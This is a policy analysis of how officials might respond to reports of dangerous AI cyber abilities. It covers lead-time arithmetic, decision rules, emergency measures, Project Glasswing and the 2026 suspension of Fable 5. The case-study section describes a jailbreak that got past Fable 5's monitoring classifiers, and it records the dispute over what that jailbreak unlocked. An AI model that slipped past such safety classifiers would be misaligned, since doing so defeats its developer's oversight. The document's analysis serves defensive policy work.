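Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, using an index that combines many kinds of test, that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber alone, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

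Four months, or about 120 days, is therefore a reasonable figure for planning, and it is at the cautious end of the cyber range.

### Calculating spare time

Spare time is what remains of the lead time, counted from discovery until hostile actors can use the capability, after the necessary work:

**spare time = lead time − (days to check + days to decide + days to protect)**

In an illustrative example, a developer reports a dangerous cyber ability 30 days before it plans to release the model. Officials need 7 days to check the report, and the owners of the affected systems need 90 days to patch them. Even if the decision takes no extra time, the work takes 97 days, which is 67 more than are available. If the developer instead withholds the model until rivals catch up after about 120 days, there are about 23 days to spare, and a month of argument about whether to act would use them all.

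The result depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and independent estimates of that lag differ by months. Lyptus put the cyber lag at 5.7 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used Epoch AI's cyber index to estimate that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) compared general scores and found that one new open-weight model was 93 days behind and another 177. The table still uses the illustrative 97 days of work and counts a month as 30 days.

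| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in days | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 120 | 23 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 120 to 210 | 23 to 113 |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Cyber | 171 | 74 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 180 to 210 | 83 to 113 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, two models | 93 and 177 | −4 and 80 |

None of these figures is a forecast for a particular ability. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The measured lag also varies by test. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building Chrome exploits 116 to 146 days after the April announcement, depending on which day in August Zhipu released it. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, it was six to seven months behind. If anyone has measured the lag for the ability named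 in the report, officials should use that figure.

The estimates also cover only one way of losing control. Theft of the model can end the lead time in a day. A rival developer with a closed model can also shorten it. If the lead time had ended with GPT-5.5, at 16 days, the example would have been 81 days short. Whether a closed model should count depends on how well the rival guards it.

The figures for cyber can't be used to estimate the lag for biology, which could be much longer or shorter. A model that helps design viruses depends on different training data, and its users need a laboratory.

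The figure of 120 days may be too pessimistic. The estimates measure the time from one public release to the next, while the example counts from the day the report arrives, 30 days before the planned release. Withholding the model may also slow rivals down, because they cannot train on its answers. On the other hand, UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so its estimate of the lag is probably slightly too long.

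The number of days needed for protection is at least as uncertain. A software maker may write a fix in days, but it protects nobody until users install it. Publishing the fix can even help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. The computing cost about $1,000. Makers of widely used software therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

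Other defenders are slower. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The same lead time may leave a browser maker with weeks to spare and a hospital months short. Officials should therefore calculate spare time separately for each important group of defenders, because an average would hide the hospital's shortfall.

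Some of the work can also overlap. If defenders start patching on the day the report arrives, the work in the example takes 90 days rather than 97, which cuts the shortfall to 60 days or raises the spare time to 30. Asking software makers to prepare does little harm even if the report turns out to be wrong, and much less than shutting off a model that many people use.

### When to act before the check is finished

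For the expensive measures, officials can compare the harm they expect to prevent each day with the daily cost of the measure. They should restrict the model if

**p × e × h > c**

where *p* is the chance that the report is right, *e* is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, *h* is the daily harm if the report is right and *c* is the daily cost of the measure.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the report is right, the harm would be $50 million a day and the restriction would cost $8 million a day. If the restriction would prevent all the harm, its expected benefit is 0.2 × 1 × $50 million, or $10 million a day, and officials should act. If it would prevent only 30% of the harm, the expected benefit falls to $3 million a day and they should not. A report can therefore justify action even when it is probably wrong, and a weak measure may not be worth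 taking even against a serious danger.

The value of *e* depends mostly on whether other models have the ability. It could be close to 1 if only one company's model has it, but it drops sharply if attackers can switch to another model. Checking rival models may therefore be more useful to officials than spending a week improving their estimate of *p*.

Under the rule, a check is useful if its result could change the decision. Say a test detects a real ability 80% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time when the ability is absent. If the report initially has a 20% chance of being right, a positive result raises that to about 67%. Even the measure that prevents only 30% of the harm is then worth $10 million a day and meets the condition. A negative result lowers the chance to about 5%. Even the fully effective measure is then worth only $2.6 million a day, so officials should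 lift it if they have already imposed it. If no likely result would change the decision, they need not wait for the test.

The rule treats each day's harm as separate, which is wrong when the harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or undo a pandemic. When a developer is about to publish a model's weights, officials should compare the drawbacks of a short delay with all the later harm that publication could make possible. Because officials can lift a restriction later, the comparison usually favours delay, as long as the delay has an end date and somebody is using the time to check the report.

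Repeated false alarms weaken the case for acting. If officials restrict ten models for a week each, at the costs above and with a 20% chance of being right each time, they can expect to be wrong about eight of them. The ten restrictions cost $560 million, including $448 million for the eight mistakes. If the measures are fully effective, the rule still favors acting, because the two correct restrictions prevent $700 million in harm. But the rule leaves out how false alarms change behavior. After a few needless restrictions, companies may test or report less, and defenders may stop taking warnings seriously. Officials could add an estimate of that damage to *c*, and the estimate should rise with each false alarm.

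The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows the numbers. Estimates of daily harm could range from $5 million to $500 million, which in the first example would put the expected benefit anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. People can also disagree strongly about *p*, as the dispute over the Fable 5 evidence showed in June 2026. The rule is more useful for calculating how large the harm must be to justify a measure. At a 20% chance of being right, a fully effective measure costing $8 million a day is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $40 million a day. For the measure that prevents 30% of the harm, the threshold is about $133 million a day. Experts who cannot agree on an exact estimate may still agree on whether the harm would be above or below these thresholds.

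Officials should do as much of this as possible in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends that governments write plans for particular dangers, with triggers for putting them into effect, and practise them in drills. A trigger can be a test result that everyone has agreed to treat as sufficient evidence, so there is less to argue about when a company is losing money every day.

### Sorting reports with a decision tree

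Most reports will not justify a calculation of this kind, and an office that receives several a week needs a quicker way to sort them. CISA sorts software flaws with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree in which the answers to a series of questions lead to an instruction. The main questions are whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it would give them and how badly it would affect essential services and the public. "Track" means to fix the flaw on the normal schedule, "Attend" means sooner and "Act" means as soon as possible.

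The questions need to change for capability reports, since there may be no attack yet and no single flaw to fix. A suitable tree could ask:

- **How strong is the evidence?** A claim, a developer's documented test or an independent confirmation.
- **Who can use the ability with the safeguards off?** Only the developer, a limited group or anyone.
- **Do other models have it?** None, closed models with working safeguards or open-weight models.
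- **Is there time to spare?** Yes, or no.
- **Could the harm be undone?** Yes, or no.

SSVC is "stakeholder-specific" because different organisations can reach different answers about the same flaw. This is its most useful feature for AI, because an office that can restrict a model and an agency that protects power stations need separate instructions. The following ratings are illustrative.

| Report | Office that can restrict the model | Agency that protects the affected systems |
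|---|---|---|
| An unconfirmed claim about an unreleased model, with time to spare | Track | Track |
| A documented test by the developer, with release in 30 days and a 67-day shortfall | Act, by seeking a delay | Attend, by starting repairs |
| A confirmed ability with limited access, while a guarded rival model also has it | Attend, and cover both models | Act |
| A confirmed ability in an open-weight model that anyone can download | Track, since nobody can recall it | Act |

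In the last row, a single urgency score would be high and might lead officials to impose a restriction that could no longer work.

A tree avoids the false precision of a dollar estimate, but somebody still has to decide what each of the 108 combinations of answers to the five questions above means. CISA can check its ratings of software flaws against thousands of cases in which attackers did or did not exploit them. There are far fewer capability reports to learn from, so a new tree would depend mainly on judgement for its first few years. The classified test under Executive Order 14409 might eventually supply consistent evidence for the cyber branch, but not for biology.

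The tree also needs a rule for missing answers, because in the first hours officials may know only that a developer has made an alarming claim. A sensible rule is to assume the worst when considering actions that take little effort, such as calling the developer or asking a software maker to prepare, but to require at least one documented test before actions that take much more. Treating every unknown as the worst case would rate almost every report "Act", while treating unknowns as harmless would give a poorly documented warning from an outsider the lowest priority. Officials should rate the report again whenever an answer changes, because a new open-weight model can move it to a different branch overnight.

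## Choosing an emergency measure and its legal basis

Officials who decide to act can choose from six main measures. The table orders them by how coercive they are, from a warning to a compulsory withdrawal. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Measure | How fast it works | What it needs | What it cannot reach | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | Hours to days | Up-to-date contacts and advice they can follow | Organisations with no security staff | Recipients do nothing, or the warning leaks |
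| Coordinate patching | Weeks to months | People to confirm flaws and write fixes | Software that nobody maintains | Unfixed reports pile up |
| Give defenders early access to the model | Days to begin, months to pay off | The developer's consent, computing and skilled staff | Everyone left off the list | Defenders find flaws much faster than they fix them |
| Ask the developer to delay or restrict | The same day | A willing developer | Rival developers and stolen copies | The developer releases anyway, or a rival does |
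| Order protection of government systems | Hours to order, days or weeks to carry out | Authority over agencies, and a list of what they run | Private companies | Agencies miss the deadline |
| Compel restriction or withdrawal | Hours to days | A legal power that already exists | Foreign developers and stolen copies | Attackers switch to another model |

A weaker measure can protect better than a stronger one. Requests and orders to a developer come too late once it has published a model's weights. Officials could ask download sites to remove the files, but existing copies could keep spreading. Early access also gives defenders no head start, because attackers have the same model. Warnings, patches and orders to government agencies still work because they protect the systems under attack, whoever has the model.

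Officials can take the measures in any order. Patching takes the longest to work, so it should start first, and a request to the developer can allow more time for it. Withdrawing a model from everyone also takes it away from defenders who are using it to find flaws, so a withdrawal order should exempt them from the start.

### Warnings, patches and requests

A warning is most useful when it names a flaw and a fix. If officials know only that a model is good at finding unknown flaws, they can offer little more than general advice. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic told network operators to install patches faster, require a second proof of identity at login and keep full logs. The last two measures help even when a patch arrives late.

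Coordinated patching deals with flaws that somebody has already found. By convention, the finder tells the software's maker privately and waits to publish until 90 days have passed or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. The wait gives users time to install the fix. The process works well for a few flaws at a time, but a capable model can find thousands, and the maker may need most of the 90 days just to read the reports.

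A government needs no legal power to make a request to a developer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a developer that had shown its new models to the US government released them first to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request. The developer also told the government who the partners were and called the arrangement a short-term step. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to restrict its models, so the developer had good reason to think that refusing might lead to an order.

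Requests to delay a release are becoming more burdensome for developers, who now release models more often. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 days in 2023. A 30-day delay took up less than a fifth of that gap in 2023 and now takes up about three-fifths.

Governments can protect their own systems without the developer's help. The US Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the devices they issue. Such a ban keeps officials from sending sensitive data to a model or relying on its answers. It does not stop an attacker from using the same model against the agency, so the agency also has to patch its systems.

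### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders early access. Anthropic chose the participants itself. At launch on 7 April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group filled gaps in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

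The partners found flaws quickly, and by 22 May they had more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws the partners found have been fixed in total. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

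Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Its models produce "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that no one has checked yet. Outside security firms check some candidates, and Anthropic or the firms report them to the software's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports unchecked. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

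| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. The share of reports patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Many of the reports were recent, so the 12% figure understates how fast maintainers worked. But by November, the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all more than five months old, and even if all 629 patches had gone to them, only 39% would have been patched. The 90 days allowed for patching in the earlier spare-time example is therefore too optimistic for much open-source software.

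Some of the backlog will never need a patch, because it includes duplicates, false alarms and flaws too minor to fix. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But Anthropic acknowledged in the May update that the low number of patches reflected a real problem, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives a much lower figure for fixes. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217 as the number of flaws the project had fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 for the same date, and neither figure includes most of the partners' own repairs.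 VulnCheck also compared its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody had reported to a maintainer.

VulnCheck's complaints about quality are stronger. It found about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger and 419 withdrawn findings. Outside firms had judged 94% of the candidates they checked to be real flaws, but that rate includes flaws others had already reported and flaws maintainers will probably never fix. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The curl project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

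VulnCheck linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The evidence is weak, because attackers never exploit most catalogued flaws, and they would also exploit few of these if the programme worked perfectly. To test the claim, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have found without the programme.

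The results suggest that a shortage of people to fix flaws limits the benefits of early access. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. By contrast, companies using an Anthropic tool to repair their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used a model already on general sale and did not have to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic reported the figure but did not give the severity of the flaws.

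Besides the model credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but the credits do not pay for the time maintainers must spend checking each patch. Red Hat and its parent IBM instead provide engineers who write and test fixes for older versions of software. Their Lightwell project had fixed more than 400 flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). The companies announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for it, far more than most governments could match. A government that arranges early access should pay for repairs from the beginning and slow the search for flaws when the backlog of repairs grows.

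### Who should get early access

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. It also warns that governments will spend money and attention on guarding models instead of strengthening the systems that attackers target. Its main example is the Trump administration, which was tightening control over models while proposing to cut CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million.

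Four employees of the telecoms company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, made a related argument. They said that no developer knows all the technology that power stations, banks and phone networks use, so a developer's private list of who gets access will leave some of them unprotected. They added that a company on the list gains an advantage over competitors that are not. They wanted public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, the order in which they get access, who coordinates and who sets the rules. Comcast would probably benefit from such rules, but that does not make the argument wrong.

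In its May update, Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It warned that a release without them would make attacks much cheaper and easier for almost anyone. The Stimson Center accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but objected to restriction as a long-term strategy because open models would soon catch up. GLM-5.3 largely confirmed that prediction within months.

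Wider access would probably not have produced many more open-source patches, because maintainers were already overwhelmed. It could have helped organisations that had staff to repair their own code but had not been given access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, but about 200 organisations had them in June. The critics' objections to who chose the participants and how slowly access expanded are therefore stronger than their objection to restricting the model in April.

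Governments can have both a restricted model and broader defence if someone pays for both. Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, proposed a one-time $500 million federal programme to match spending on AI tools that find and reduce flaws in critical systems. The programme would cover energy, water, transport and health care. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work, which would also partly address the objection about power.

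### Legal powers for stronger measures

Most of the laws that authorize compulsory measures were written for other dangers, so a power that a government can use quickly may not fit the case. The speeds are again estimates.

| Power | Earliest effect | Duration | Review | Used to restrict an AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter or interim export control | The same day | No fixed end | Regular reports to Congress, limited review by courts | Yes, in June 2026 |
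| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Days | One year, renewable | Congress and courts | No known case |
| Defense Production Act | Days for a priority order | No fixed end for an order, but most of the Act needs periodic renewal | Congress and courts | No known case, though it supported a duty to report |
| CISA emergency directive | Hours | The shortest period practicable | White House budget office, yearly report to Congress | No known case, and it could cover only agencies' own use |
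| CISA binding operational directive | Days to months | No fixed end | White House budget office | No known case, with the same limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Weeks, or less if urgent | No fixed end | EU courts | No known case |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Hours | 30 days at most | Parliament and courts | No |

### US export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. BIS usually imposes them by publishing a rule. It can act faster by using an "is informed" letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The regulation cited in the June letter allows this when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can give this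 notice by telephone if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days.

The other legal basis for the June letter was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires several agencies to keep identifying new technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce must then control their export, and the U.S. Code allows it to use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

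Under this wording, Commerce can impose an interim control without first writing a new regulation, but the agencies still have to identify the technology. They must consider what other countries are developing and whether controls would work, and allow a period for public comment. Commerce can act within a day of a capability report if the agencies have already done this for the type of AI model involved, but otherwise the section gives no clear way to skip the process.

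A licence requirement is less strict than a ban because the company can apply for permission. Congress's stated aim is for Commerce to decide most applications within 30 days (U.S. Code, 2023), so a company could lose its foreign customers within hours and wait a month to get them back. Although the controls are "interim", section 4817 sets no end date for them. It requires Commerce to report to Congress at least every 180 days.

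Companies have limited ability to challenge an order in court. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. They can still argue that an order exceeds what Congress authorised or violates the Constitution. One such question, disputed since June, is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

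Published open weights fall largely outside these controls because the export regulations do not cover software that its maker has made widely available. Commerce also cannot use section 4817 to control technology covered by IEEPA's exceptions, which include one for "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export regulations lack that exception. This is generally true, but section 4817 applies the exception to interim controls.

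Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could next set technical thresholds for all developers through 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on a permanent list. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. A published threshold would apply to every company, whereas a letter binds only the company that receives it. The threshold would take longer to write than a letter, and publishing it would show foreign developers what the US government considers dangerous.

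### Other US powers

IEEPA is the law behind most US sanctions. The President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes mainly from outside the country. He can then block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but he can veto the resolution.

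An American model's ability is not in itself a foreign threat, so the President would have to base the emergency on what foreign states or criminals might do with it. President Biden used IEEPA in 2023 to limit US investment in Chinese AI companies, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA protects informational materials, which may include a model's answers and perhaps the model itself. IEEPA is therefore a doubtful basis for cutting off ordinary users, though it could support action against a named hostile group.

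The Defense Production Act is better suited to helping defenders than to restricting a model. It allows the President to make companies fill orders needed for national defence before their other orders, and it defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. He could use it to make companies provide computing or security services to hospitals and power companies first. He cannot use this power to control general civilian sales of a material unless the material is scarce, essential to defence and impossible to secure in another way. An AI model can serve many users at once, so it is hard to see how scarcity would justify withdrawing one.

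The Act also protects companies from some antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. Rival developers could use such an agreement to share test results, which they have been wary of doing. Officials must consult companies and publish the terms before approving an agreement, so it is useful in an emergency only if they have prepared it in advance.

An emergency directive is one of two kinds of order that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give civilian federal agencies. CISA can issue one only in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat, flaw or incident that seriously endangers an agency's information security. It must specify how long the directive will last and choose the least intrusive means available. On 13 December 2020, after attackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software, CISA told agencies to disconnect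 the affected products immediately and report by noon the next day.

A binding operational directive covers longer-lasting risks and can stay in force for years. In 2021, CISA used one to create a list of flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix each newly added flaw. A flaw that only an AI model had found would not qualify for that list until somebody exploited it. CISA could address such a flaw with an emergency directive, which requires only a suspected threat. Neither kind of directive covers military or intelligence systems, or private companies, except when they run systems for a federal agency.

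None of these US powers plainly allows the government to make an American developer stop serving American customers because of what its model can do. Export controls and IEEPA deal with foreigners, the Defense Production Act with supply, and CISA's directives with government systems. In June, Americans lost access only because Anthropic said it could not separate them from foreign users quickly enough.

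### The EU and the United Kingdom

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. This is formally a request, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

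The usual route begins with evidence about the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model, including through access to its source code. A capability report could start this process, since no one needs to have been harmed first. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases.

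The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Commission could therefore order the developer of such a model to withdraw it. That might remove the model from commercial services in Europe, but copies would stay on users' own computers.

The Civil Contingencies Act allows the British government to make temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament. An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and it must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers must also believe that the need is urgent and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations must be proportionate, but the government can use them to prohibit activities and take over property. These powers are probably broad enough to cover shutting down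 a model's service in the UK.

The condition that an emergency be "about to occur" would be hard to meet with most capability reports. A test result and a release date 30 days away might not be enough, but evidence that a criminal group had stolen the model and was preparing to attack hospitals probably would be.

Emergency regulations under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. The government did not use the Act even for COVID-19. Parliament passed a separate law in days instead. A minister facing a dangerous model would probably begin by asking the company to restrict it voluntarily.

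## The US suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

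### Release and shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

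Officials knew that the release was coming. According to Anthropic, the US government and UK AISI were among the testers who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No official has publicly confirmed either version in these accounts.

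On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers. The details of the calls come from unnamed sources, and Amazon said it does not discuss such conversations. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access.

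The main events of 12 June took less than a day:

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | Anthropic |
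| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Both sides agree that officials made a request before issuing an order, but they differ on how much officials explained. The Anthropic source said the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "is informed" letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

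### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, set out the government's case on X the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Rozenshtein also quotes him as saying that the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon".

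A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic said that the bypass had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company thought that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models.

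Neither side denied that the bypass worked, but they disagreed about what it gave an attacker. Sacks said it gave access to Mythos, while Anthropic said it let users do routine security work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

### What evidence exists

Anthropic repeated the tasks from the Amazon report with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

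Anyone with the report could check these specific claims, but Anthropic had strong reasons to want this result. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had just filed for a stock market listing and was valued at $965 billion.

The most detailed outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In the company's post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, so the test did not show that the bypass could be used to find unknown flaws in real systems. She considered the results ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had given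 her the report and asked for her opinion, and her post contains no new tests.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and also concluded that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. The signatures show how much defenders valued the models, but they are weak evidence about the jailbreak itself because, by Moussouris's account, her colleagues had not read the report.

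CAISI was in the best position to judge the safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and improved versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is striking because CAISI is part of the department that had suspended the model, but the public account of its judgement comes from Anthropic.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI already thought well of the original safeguards on 12 June, its assessment can hardly have supported the order. CAISI may have reached that view later, or officials may have had other evidence. Press reports mentioned concerns about Chinese access to Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export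 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the sourcing for the alleged link to China as thin.

The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on how serious the Amazon finding was. It cannot rule out a separate, secret reason for the order.

### How much harm the suspension could prevent

Early action is justified when it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. Officials had little reason to doubt that the bypass worked, so the dispute was mainly about how much of the harm a suspension would prevent. That depended on whether attackers could do the same work with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7.

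The earlier example used invented figures of $50 million a day in harm and $8 million a day for the cost of the measure. At those figures, a suspension would have to prevent at least 16% of the harm to be justified, even if the report behind it were certainly right. Anthropic's tests suggest that the actual share was close to zero for the flaws in the Amazon report.

The government had a better argument about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within two days of the release, and someone else might soon have found a broader jailbreak. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal one, and it describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A user who fully unlocked Fable 5 would have had abilities that no rival model offered.

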